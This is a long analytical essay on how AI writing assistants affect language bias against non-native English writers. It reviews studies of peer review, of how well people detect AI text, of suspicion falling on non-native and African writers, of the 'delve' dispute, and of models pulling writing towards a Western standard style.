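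Lepp and Smith call the improvement muted and inconclusive because the error bars before and after mostly overlap, but overlapping error bars can still hide a real difference. If the two periods are independent, the reductions in the criticism and ratings gaps for Asian institutions are both larger than chance would normally produce (z is about 2.7 for each), while those for TOEFL-required countries are not (1.5 and 1.9). Relative to their starting size, the reductions in the criticism gaps were also too large to call muted, at half for TOEFL-required countries and four fifths for Asian institutions.

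It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the fall, and Lepp and Smith do not claim that it did. The 2024 conference had 7,243 submissions with about four reviews each, so roughly a third of the 42,387 "after" reviews must come from the 2023 conference. Authors submitted those papers two months before ChatGPT's release. Including these reviews would dilute any effect of ChatGPT, but the improvement may also have begun before its release. Referees may also have started using chatbots to write their reviews.

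To find out why any gap remained, Lepp interviewed 14 conference participants, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several said that wrong tenses, missing plurals and long, clumsy sentences suggested that an author was not a native speaker, which in turn suggested weaker science. One referee from China said he graded papers more harshly when he believed their authors were in China, because studying computer science at an elite university requires good English. Another interviewee thought readers would blame typos from Princeton on haste and typos from a university in a non-English-speaking country on poor English.

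Once chatbots had removed the grammar mistakes, referees found other signs that an author was not a native English speaker. They now see words like "delve" and flowery phrasing as a sign of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT as a sign of a non-native author. One referee said that non-native speakers use it more and do not notice which of its phrases are unusual in English papers. Another admitted that AI-sounding prose lowered her trust in the author, then remembered that she had just said the same about grammatical errors and acknowledged that authors are faulted either way.

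Language help can fail to remove a penalty if the referee objects to the kind of person who makes mistakes, because correcting the mistakes takes away only one way of identifying that person. Lepp says in Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) that a subconscious bias against people from China "will emerge in other ways" when software adjusts the language. Authors know this, and some told her that they edit the chatbot's style out of their papers, which is the kind of extra work the chatbot was supposed to save them.

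The interviews show that such reasoning exists but not how common it is, since Lepp recruited volunteers, mostly through social media and email. The review data suggest that this reasoning did not cancel out the benefit. Several interviewees said that they now often guess an author's background wrongly, and a referee who can't tell an author's background has less chance to penalise the author for it.

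### How well people recognise machine text

Most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse authors of using AI, summarises earlier experiments. In six of them, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions and identified the machine-written ones with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as chance. In another experiment, training raised accuracy to about 55%. People judging poems did slightly worse than chance (46.6%).

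Unlike most readers, people who use language models every day for their own writing can identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Many ICLR referees probably belong to this group. But a referee who correctly spots a chatbot's phrasing doesn't know whether the author asked it to fix three sentences or write the whole paper, and can't be sure of the author's first language.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers in each pair had access to the same chatbot, but the researchers had warned one that detection software would scan their text. Judges chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Their choices were not related to how much the writers had copied from the chatbot, so some other feature of the writing must have influenced them.

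Outside the laboratory, people rely on contradictory signs to identify AI writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman et al., 2026) analysed surveys of 74 school and university students in Vermont and 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. Over 90% of the students were confident that they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing, but some named grammar mistakes as a sign and others named the absence of mistakes. Some thought AI prose was plain and others thought it flowery. One student said it had both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors.

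The students and the Wikipedia editors also disagreed about tone. Students mostly thought AI sounded neutral and unemotional, while editors flagged text for being promotional or too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that each group calls a text AI-like when its tone doesn't fit the setting, since people expect some feeling in a friend's message but not in an encyclopedia article.

People who learned English from textbooks are more likely to write a little too formally for an email or too correctly for a chat, and several students in the survey by Morgenstern and colleagues gave those reasons for suspecting AI. One wrote that if someone's "writing is too good people will get skeptical". In *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem*, Natalia Kucirkova, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, recalls a reviewer telling her that she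 "did not sound like a human". The survey did not ask about non-native writers, so it can't show that readers suspect them more.

Wikipedia editors also gave fewer reasons for their tags over time. About half the tags came with an explanation. In January 2026 the typical explanation listed five features of the text, and by August it listed two. A growing share linked to a noticeboard where other editors discuss suspected AI text, without naming any feature. Three editors placed 70% of the tags, but the same trend appears, a little later, in the tags placed by everyone else. A writer can dispute a specific claim, such as that her article is promotional, but a bare link gives her little to answer. Morgenstern and colleagues do not estimate how many of the tags were correct.

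### Who is suspected, and what it costs them

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether a foreign name attracts suspicion. The researchers showed 272 Americans profiles of fictional freelancers with either East Asian names (Jun Liu, Fai Zhang) or White American names (Brett Larsen, Graham Meyer). Each profile had a photo and a sample press release. Humans wrote the original press releases, but in half of them the researchers replaced common words with rare ones and made some sentences wordier, so that they would sound like AI.

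Participants thought AI had generated 42.0% of the samples under East Asian names and 35.1% of those under White American names. The difference is significant in a simple model (p = .029) but not in a fuller one that includes the writing style (p = .261). The White American names, Larsen and Meyer, also appeared in two companion experiments with other participants, who suspected them 42.2% of the time in one and 40.2% in the other. Suspicion of the same two names therefore varied by up to seven points between experiments, about as much as the gap between nationalities. In the companion experiments, participants suspected men more than women (42.2% against 35.3%), and suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and White freelancers.

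This is weak evidence that readers suspect people with East Asian names more often. It doesn't show that language is the reason either. Participants may have thought Asian freelancers were more interested in technology, an explanation Kadoma and colleagues also consider.

Participants who were sure that a person had written the sample put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who were sure that AI had written it. The gap was the same for both nationalities. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, and participants who disliked a press release may have blamed AI for it, so suspicion itself could have lowered ratings by well under 35 points.

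These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the "discount for suspected AI use" contributes to the outcome gap. If the seven-point difference in suspicion is real and suspicion alone causes the whole 35-point drop, East Asian freelancers lose about 2.4 points more than White American ones (0.069 × 35). The data are equally consistent with a smaller discount or none. The larger result is that readers who know to look for AI suspect over a third of human-written texts. This suspicion harms native and non-native writers alike, so it adds little to the gap between them.

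Some readers know about AI help because the writer tells them. Kadoma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an email less after learning that AI had helped to write it. The Dutch recruiters, by contrast, graded cover letters no differently on average when they knew which students had used ChatGPT. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports that code reviewers who saw a label disclosing AI use did not rate the programmer as less competent or lazier. The confidence interval rules out a penalty of more than 0.13 on the researchers' standardised scale, while an earlier experiment had found one equivalent to about 0.28. Some reviewers may have missed the label, but others noticed it, since 28 of 238 comments on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabelled code. Programmers are used to AI help, and readers of prose may become used to it too.

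In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), language models gave papers about the same rating whether the authors disclosed AI writing help or said they had used no AI. Every model lowered its rating when the statement named an AI as the author, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. This distinction between help and authorship would suit non-native writers, but human readers may be less careful about it. Disclosure can also reveal what anonymous review is meant to hide. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) points out that an author who discloses using translation software has probably told the referee that she is not a native speaker.

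None of these experiments tested whether human readers judge disclosed language help more harshly when the writer is non-native, which is the comparison that matters most here.

### The dispute over "delve"

In 2024 the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham posted on X that someone had emailed him a proposal containing the word "delve", which he called a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. Pulse's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming 'delve' is only used by ChatGPT* collects the replies. The Nigerian novelist Elnathan John answered that colonised people had had to learn English better than its owners, and were then told that nobody uses a basic word like "delve" in real life. Others said the word was common in Nigeria, particularly in speeches to formal gatherings. Graham replied that formal language was usually a mistake in emails and essays anyway, which shifted his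 objection from who wrote the text to how people should write.

The Nigerian novelist Michael Chiedoziem Chukwudera noticed this too, and argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language* that the quarrel was more about who sets the rules of English than about AI. His parents spoke Igbo to each other, people in his city spoke more Pidgin than English, and almost every year his schools set aside at least a week for vocabulary. He worries that British and American literary agents will use AI as an excuse to reject African writers. Yet he believes he can recognise machine prose by its monotonous rhythm and lack of feeling. The experiments on accuracy give him little more reason than Graham to trust his own judgement.

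Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, had a similar experience when he sent out a proposal that had taken him days. The recipient asked for "a more human touch" because the proposal sounded a little like ChatGPT. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, he traces his style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam, which gave pupils forty minutes to write an essay. Teachers drilled them to open with a proverb, use lists of "wow words" and link every paragraph to the next. He thinks chatbots write similarly because they learned from the same kind of formal, edited English that colonial schools taught.

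Another explanation is that AI companies paid people in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya to rate chatbot answers, and the raters' English influenced the models' writing. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing Meta's Llama 2, released before a large rating company closed its platform in Nigeria, with Llama 3.1, released afterwards. Training on human feedback and example answers moved Llama 2's word pairs closer to Nigerian English and Llama 3.1's further away. Chooi had to assume that Meta used that company, and the Nigerian and American texts used for comparison may differ in subject as well as dialect.

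The evidence on "delve" itself is weaker. Chooi found it about four times as often in Nigerian writing as in American English, which supports the Nigerian writers. But the Nigerian figure rests on five word pairs containing "delve", which could come from only three uses, since most uses of a word belong to two pairs. The word also became about six times as common in Llama 3.1 after this training, close to the eightfold rise in Llama 2, so Nigerian raters are not needed to explain the increase. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human raters prefer many of the words that chatbots overuse, but does not settle whether this is due to the raters' backgrounds or the task. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from the other words, perhaps because they already associate it with AI.

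Literary prizes have also had disputes over suspected AI use this year. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize, was accused of using AI and was cleared. According to NPR, every author accused in this year's prize disputes was nonwhite. That pattern is worrying, but the Caine Prize is for African writing, so an accused winner would probably be nonwhite anyway. The pattern would be more informative if we knew how many white authors won comparable prizes without being accused.

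### When suspicion is reasonable

Graham could reply that chatbots really do use "delve" far more than people, and that a busy reader has to use whatever clues there are. A clue should indeed change a reader's mind, by an amount that depends on who is writing:

$$\text{odds of AI after the clue} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{how often AI text contains it}}{\text{how often this writer's own text would}}$$

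In Chooi's counts, "delve" is about 16 times as common in Llama 3.1's answers as in American English, but only about four times as common as in Nigerian writing. Suppose a chatbot writes one proposal in five. The chance that a proposal containing "delve" came from the chatbot is then 80% if the sender is American and 50% if the sender is Nigerian. These percentages are only illustrative because the counts are small, but a reader who applies the American figure to everyone will accuse too many Nigerians.

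Readers' general impressions are much weaker evidence than that. Someone who is right 52% of the time about both human and machine text should multiply the odds of AI help by only 1.08 (0.52 ÷ 0.48). If that reader starts from Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedical papers, the chance that a paper that "feels like AI" had AI help rises from 72% to 74% for authors outside the main English-speaking countries, and from 37% to 39% for authors within them. Where the author works therefore affects the reader's suspicion far more than the text does. People who use chatbots daily can do better than this, but few readers know their own accuracy.

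Readers who correctly guess that AI helped with a piece of writing still learn little about its quality. At *Organization Science*, light AI use did not harm papers, and about 30% of even the most heavily assisted ones passed the editors' initial screening.

An editor with 250 manuscripts has a fair reason to check the references and data first in a paper she suspects AI wrote. Once she has read its methods and found them sound, she has no fair reason to lower its score, because she then has better evidence than her guess about the prose. A recruiter is in a harder position because he can't see the applicant's work directly. If he thinks a chatbot wrote a letter, he can reasonably stop counting its polish in the applicant's favour. But he has no similar reason to rate her below someone who sent no letter, unless the employer banned AI or has evidence that AI users do worse in the job.

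## Pressure towards one standard style

The quarrel over "delve" was partly about whose formal English counts as normal. Writing assistants affect what counts as normal even when no reader suspects their use, because they move different people's texts towards the same style. The outcome gap doesn't measure the resulting loss of personal style, such as the removal of the noodle-stall story from Thuy's letter. But if readers reward one kind of English, moving texts towards it may also be how assistants reduce the language penalty.

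### Why assistants make texts more alike

The probability a model assigns to a phrase depends on its training text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) notes that this text leans towards Western-style English and Western ideas. "Kindly do the needful" is an ordinary request in an Indian office but rare in American prose, so a model asked to make an email containing it more professional will probably replace it with something like "please take care of this".

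Tuning a model towards the answers that raters prefer narrows its range of styles further, because a rater in Pune who likes "do the needful" has little influence on a score averaged over people who have never heard the phrase.

A suggestion changes a text only if the writer accepts it, but software often makes accepting the easiest option. In an email program that completes sentences, accepting takes one key, and the writer usually can't ask for a different style.

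*Default Lock-In*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that attributing homogenization to data and tuning mistakes a symptom for the cause. It describes homogenization as an economic equilibrium in which unequal access to computing power keeps models with Western defaults in use around the world. This could explain why the defaults persist, while data and tuning explain how they get into a sentence.

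Several teams have measured the effect by having models rewrite existing texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The rewrites kept the core content, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, which is a fall of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation.

The amount of change depends heavily on the model. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a conference paper by Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang, who had models process texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.26% of the idioms, politeness conventions and other markers of these varieties. Mistral-7B removed 20.5% and Qwen3-8B removed 3.5%. The researchers consider the meaning well preserved because the average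 similarity was 0.748, where 1 is identical, but some meanings may still have changed at that score.

Models can also differ in what they change. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, had four models polish 106 argumentative essays by Chinese university students with upper-intermediate English. Words that address or include the reader, such as "you" and "we", fell from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6. Cautious words like "perhaps" fell by half with Gemini 1.5, hardly changed with GPT-4o and became slightly more common with DeepSeek V3.2.

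Liu and Zhu probably caused some of this by asking for text that met the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse". A student who asked only for correct grammar might have kept more of her "we"s. Liu and Zhu also take the smaller spread between the polished essays as evidence that the students' styles had merged, but the spread shrank partly because words that hardly appear can't vary much. Relative to their average frequency, the spread in "we" and "you" grew with three of the four models.

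### Who notices what a suggestion changes

A writing assistant might change a nurse's sentence "the drug may help some patients" to "the drug helps patients". A fluent writer would probably notice that both cautions, "may" and "some", are gone. Someone who uses the assistant because she doesn't trust her own English may think the change is a correction, because she lacks the knowledge she would need to reject it.

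Asking a model only for corrections doesn't remove the risk. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques and colleagues, 2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays from 2021 even when told to make only grammar edits. In a separate experiment with people, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users also said more often that the writing was not in their voice, which means many people notice the loss, at least afterwards.

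The claim that non-native writers notice less has circulated widely this year, but little evidence supports it. One source is a quotation in a Mastodon post, which says that many non-native writers "cannot confidently judge" whether their own wording is better than the AI's. The news aggregator PulseAugur summarises the post, classes it as opinion, and gives neither the quotation's author nor any data. The MIT Faculty Newsletter (2026) makes a related argument. MIT's writing teachers recommended a foundational course to more than 40 new students, but only five took it. The teachers suspect that students with less confidence in their English find AI more tempting, but they call the evidence circumstantial. Low confidence would explain why students use the tools more, but it would not show that they are worse at judging the results.

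*Bridging or broadening Gaps*, an experiment from the University of California, Riverside, comes closer to testing the choice itself. In it, 327 native and non-native English writers in the United States wrote a cover letter for a hypothetical job. Researchers then randomly gave each person an AI-written text with either simple or advanced vocabulary, and each could use as much of it as they liked to revise the letter. Software measured how much of the AI text ended up in the final version.

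Non-native writers preferred the simpler text, and native writers tended to use the advanced one. The difference was larger among people with little confidence in their writing. Participants also said whether they thought the AI text was better than their own, but their answers did not explain the pattern.

This is evidence against the idea that non-native writers accept whatever looks most impressive. They may choose words they can check, or words that still sound like them. That caution protects them from some errors, but it can also leave a vocabulary gap between the two groups even when both use the same tool. The experiment did not test whether either group noticed changes in tone or meaning. *Trading Voice for Grammar* (2026), an ongoing study in which native and non-native writers think aloud while considering suggestions, may give a more direct answer. Its preliminary finding is that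 people struggle to balance correct grammar with their own expression.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on how accepted suggestions change a text. The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the US, all of whom had always lived in their country of birth. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Of the participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, had autocomplete. Whenever they paused, GPT-4o proposed up to ten words in grey, which they could accept with Tab.

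The model defaulted to Western examples without being told to and offered Indian ones only once the writer had supplied Indian context, so adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" made no visible difference in a preliminary check. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

| | Indians without AI | Indians with AI | Americans without AI | Americans with AI |
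|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of final text from suggestions | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | – | 25% | – | 19% |

The Indian writers saved 35% of their time and the Americans 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .34). Yet Agarwal and colleagues say in their abstract that Americans gained more, because Americans had a higher writing speed per accepted suggestion. This measure counts a writer's whole speed, including the speed she could have reached without help, so two people who write equally fast get different scores if one accepts four suggestions and the other two. The Indian writers' lower score reflects that they accepted more suggestions, and is poor evidence that they benefited less.

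The researchers also report that Indians modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), and conclude that the suggestions suited them less. They tested this difference on 100 artificial resamplings of the data for each group, but such a test becomes statistically significant if enough samples are drawn. The resamplings show an uncertainty of about four or five points for each group, so a four-point difference could easily be chance.

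The changes in the texts are better established. The researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its language and content, then compared the lists for essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a moderate effect (d = 0.44). The change was larger when only the Indians used AI (d = 0.22) than when only the Americans did (d = 0.12), so the shift was mostly towards American writing. The very small p-values are misleading, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

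A second test partly avoids this problem. A program trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written an essay was right 90.6% of the time when the writers worked without AI and 83.5% when they used it. For emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's nationality, so the suggestions must have changed something less obvious, perhaps how people ask a superior for a favour.

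The Diwali essays give concrete examples of what was lost. People writing unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers over several days. With suggestions, they wrote more about lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. One unaided writer described making biryani "in Malabar style" with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and a date chutney. With AI, biryani was described as having "rich flavors and spices", a description that might suit foreign readers.

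There is also weak evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices. Three essays that Indians wrote with AI named sushi as the favourite food, and none written without it did. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the essays written with AI and 54% of those written without it. The groups were so small that both differences could easily be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

The Indian participants used a narrower range of words than the Americans when they wrote without AI, but the difference disappeared when they wrote with it. Agarwal and colleagues count this as homogenization, though a student who wanted a larger vocabulary would call it help. Grammar correction alone doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

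Nearly all the Indian participants reported speaking English, and the software drafted text instead of correcting it. The results therefore apply mainly to fluent speakers who accept ready-made phrases. A spelling checker would not have replaced content such as a Malabar recipe.

### How far scientific English has moved

Published research is a better place than a paid writing task to look for lasting convergence. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English*, compared American papers with 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 that had at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They used text embeddings, in which a language model turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is

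$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and lower the more they differ. A Swiss chemistry paper from 2022, for example, gets its average similarity to all the chemistry papers of 2022 whose authors worked only in the US.

The researchers labelled a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one chatbot-favoured word whose use in that field had at least quadrupled since 2021. They then measured how the difference between labelled and unlabelled papers in the same journal and year had changed since 2022. They report that the labelled papers moved closer to American ones by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Judging by their regression coefficients, these shifts are thousandths of a point on the similarity scale, where the average was already 0.82 and the standard deviation was 0.03.

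| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in similarity | 0.0015 | 0.004 |
| Compared with the 0.82 average | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| In standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Places gained by a middling paper in a ranking of 100 | 2 | 5 |

This shift is small, but the comparison probably understates it. The researchers labelled only about 6% of their observations as assisted, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of biomedical papers in 2024 were assisted. Many of the papers counted as unassisted may therefore also have had help, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

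Embeddings capture topic as well as style. A Brazilian paper on breast cancer will probably score as more similar to American papers than one on Chagas disease by the same author, because American researchers publish more on breast cancer. In the life sciences, similarity to American papers fell in 2023, which Filimonovic and colleagues attribute to the decline of COVID-19 research, which researchers worldwide had been writing about. When medicine was excluded, the trend was upward. Comparing papers within the same journal and year removes much of the influence of topic, but a materials science journal still publishes on both fashionable and unfashionable materials.

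The label is also doubtful because the words partly identify authors or subjects that were close to the American norm anyway. In 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, papers with these words were already 0.004 closer to American writing than the others, which is as much as they gained by 2024. When the researchers required two such words instead of one, the 2023 effect disappeared and the 2024 effect shrank.

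Other checks support the finding. The result was much the same when the benchmark was American papers from 2021, so it does not just reflect both groups moving towards a chatbot's style. By 2024 the shift was also larger among authors who would gain most from language help. It was 0.005 for teams from a single country and 0.003 for international teams, and it was slightly larger where the national language is distant from English. Filimonovic and colleagues also describe a stronger effect in less prestigious journals, but the estimates for more and less prestigious journals are identical to three decimal places.

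Vocabulary is a simpler measure. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) analysed 1.25 million abstracts posted on the preprint site arXiv from January 2018 to November 2024. They had GPT-4o classify authors as native or non-native by name, and a manual check of 100 authors suggested it was right about 90% of the time. For each abstract they divided the number of different words by the total number of words, then compared the results after ChatGPT's release with a forecast from the earlier trend.

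In the last five weeks of the data, teams of non-native authors used a wider vocabulary than forecast by about 0.2 standard deviations, and mixed teams by 0.15. The estimated rise for native teams was 0.07, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The gap between native and non-native teams had closed by November 2024, when non-native teams had the most varied vocabulary of the three groups. The gap had always been small, with the vocabulary ratio over the whole period averaging 0.634 for native teams and 0.628 for non-native ones.

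Chatbots probably pull everyone towards their own style, and non-native authors, who use them more, have moved further. From the same data, Dalaman and colleagues also calculated a readability score based on the length of words and sentences. Non-native teams' abstracts were already slightly harder to read on average, and the difficulty then rose by 0.88 US school grades for them and by 0.56 for native teams. If assistants were simply moving non-native authors towards the way native authors write, this gap should have narrowed, but it widened.

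### Recognising a writer's first language

Another way to test for homogenization is to see whether a program can still identify an author's native language from their writing. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals*, trained two open models to sort abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They labelled the abstracts using both the authors' names and their institutions. The test set contained 50 language technology papers per group from each of three periods.

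Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The model built on Qwen3 was right for 72.8% of papers from 2015 or earlier, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Over the same periods, the accuracy of the model built on Gemma 3 fell from 71.8% to 62.8% and then 59.0%. For both models, only the first fall is statistically significant. It coincides with Google's introduction of much better machine translation in 2016, so texts had apparently begun to converge before writers could get help from chatbots.

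The table gives the first model's F1 score for each group. F1 combines the share of a group's papers that the model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns a paper to that group. A perfect score is 1.

| Author group | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| British English | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
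| German | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Japanese authors have become much harder to recognise, while Chinese authors are almost as easy to recognise as before. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers rely on Chinese models, which may normalise English differently, but they have no data on which tools the authors used. British authors, who are native speakers, have also become harder to recognise, and the second model mostly misclassified them as American.

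The researchers tested the effect of chatbots alone by having models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions that ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the first classifier's average score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, and the share of British papers it identified fell from 56% to 11%. Utami and Sasano regard this as an upper bound on the effect, since real authors don't put every abstract through a chatbot.

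Changes of topic could also have made the later papers harder to classify. With only 400 papers per period, some of them duplicates because there were too few Korean ones, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of chatbots. French, German and Italian authors did change their writing, though. They now use fewer articles ("a", "the") than before, at rates closer to those once typical of East Asian authors. Native English isn't taught that way, so the change fits the idea that the common style is that of the chatbots.

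### A barrier falling or one norm winning

Filimonovic and colleagues think their result may mean that a language barrier is falling, with effects like those of freer trade. Authors whom the barrier kept out could compete, weaker native English-speaking authors would face more competition, and readers would get a wider range of ideas. The result may equally mean that authors everywhere depend on a standard they did not set, and on software to reach it. The similarity score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because correcting a verb and losing a distinctive phrase both shift it in the same direction.

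Whether writers benefit from adopting a standard style depends largely on what readers reward once the errors are gone. If readers object only to mistakes, an author gains nothing by moving closer to American style than correct English requires. The AI reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues fit this pattern, as they did not score correct papers lower for being in a plainer non-native style. The Swedish employers fit it less clearly. They sent more invitations with each step towards native-like writing, but the letters also differed in their mistakes. Where readers do reward native style itself, an assistant lets writers meet that preference but doesn't make it fairer.

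Linguists who study World Englishes treat Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English as varieties with their own conventions rather than as failed attempts at British or American English. On this view, an assistant that "corrects" a Nigerian politeness formula is making an error. Some researchers on second-language writing extend the argument to learners. Liu and Zhu regard the Chinese students' "we" and "you" as deliberate ways of building solidarity with the reader. *Resisting Homogenization in EAL Writing Education* (Sun, 2026) uses screen recordings, drafts and interviews to study how Chinese students wrote with AI. The students gained fluency and efficiency, but Sun found that the tools reinforced Western norms. Sun recommends that teachers treat all of a student's languages as assets.

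Academic philosophers are having a similar argument about copyediting. *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 3* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses a critic's complaint that publishers edit for a reader from the dominant culture, and whether "clarity" in philosophy also means clarity to that reader. It cites the Barcelona Principles, which urge philosophers to be aware that readers may judge native and non-native speakers differently.

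Many writers, however, want the standard form. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Published Voice* (2026) reports that for over 24 years authors have asked the editors at Editage, an editing company, to make their manuscripts "more native". Most of those requests came before chatbots. Editage profits from them, but authors have good reason to ask, since over 40% of the non-native researchers whom Amano and colleagues surveyed said that journals regularly told them to improve their English. Defending one's own variety of English in print is also riskier for a doctoral student with one paper under review than for a professor with a permanent post.

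Both sides can be right, because conforming may be best for each author but bad for authors as a group. An author who conforms is safer whatever the others do. But if everyone conforms, editors rarely see good work in another style and have no reason to get used to it, so the next author who writes that way will seem even more out of place.

### Harm to writers, varieties and readers

A writing assistant harms a writer when it changes her meaning, or when the text no longer sounds like her and she minds. If it turns a cardiologist's "may help" into "helps", the paper claims more than the cardiologist meant, which is a problem even if nobody objects to the style. Loss of voice is harder to count as harm, because some people are glad to lose it. A Turkish engineer may be happy for her technical reports to sound like everyone else's, but she might object if software did the same to a eulogy.

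Harm to a language variety builds up from many small changes, each of which the writer may have wanted. A single email in Lagos matters little, but a variety's forms stay acceptable in offices and schools only if people write in it. In Navneet's experiment, models removed 10% of markers from texts the researchers gave them, which does not show that Nigerians or Singaporeans have begun to write or speak differently. The harm also isn't limited to non-native writers. Many people who use Singaporean English grew up with it, so they are native speakers whose English an assistant treats as foreign.

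Readers lose information when an assistant smooths a text. Sourati and colleagues warn that psychologists, doctors and employers draw conclusions from how people write, and that those conclusions become less reliable after smoothing. A reader of the assisted biryani essays also learns less about biryani. But if the original was full of errors, the assisted version is easier to follow.

A standard style can hide where an author comes from, which is a loss to some readers but sometimes protects the author. Linguists would like to be able to recognise a Japanese author's English, but one referee told Lepp that he marks papers more harshly when he believes their authors are in China.

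## What fair design and evaluation would require

How a non-native writer fares depends on the software, the people who judge her text and the rules they work under, and any of these can cancel out an improvement in another. For example, a tool that kept every "may" in a cardiologist's abstract would help her little if the referee marked down papers he thought came from China.

### Explaining each change

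Kim and Kim (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, interviewed 15 people who used AI to paraphrase their English. The participants struggled to judge the suggestions, largely because the tools didn't explain them. A tool could show each change separately, as tracked changes do, and attach a reason. *EXCGEC* (2024), a benchmark for correcting Chinese, has a usable format. Each edit is labeled with an error type, a severity from 1 to 5, and a description that gives the rule, how the sentence breaks it and how to fix it. For "three week", the description might be "A countable noun after 'three' must be plural, so 'week' needs an 's'."

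In *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) had 22 Korean students write academic emails using a paraphrasing tool with several aids for judging its suggestions. When students selected text, the tool offered four paraphrases. For each one, they could open a quality score, a Korean translation or an explanation of its tone, and they could also look up example sentences and word frequencies. Students used at least one aid in 75% of their 258 requests for paraphrases. Those with elementary English used an average of 2.4 aids per request, and those with upper-intermediate English used 1.2.

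The students felt more confident with the aids, and the sentences they chose had fewer errors than their originals (0.13 per sentence against 0.44). But there was no comparison group, and only 12 sentences were paraphrased without any aid, so the improvement may come from the paraphrasing alone. The aids also caused problems. One student felt obliged to check every aid, even for sentences she could easily have left alone. Another kept accepting suggestions and paraphrasing them again because the score kept rising. A third changed a correct sentence, "I just realized that I did not apply for the dorm", to "I just realized that I missed the deadline for dormitory apply", which contains an error and has a different meaning.

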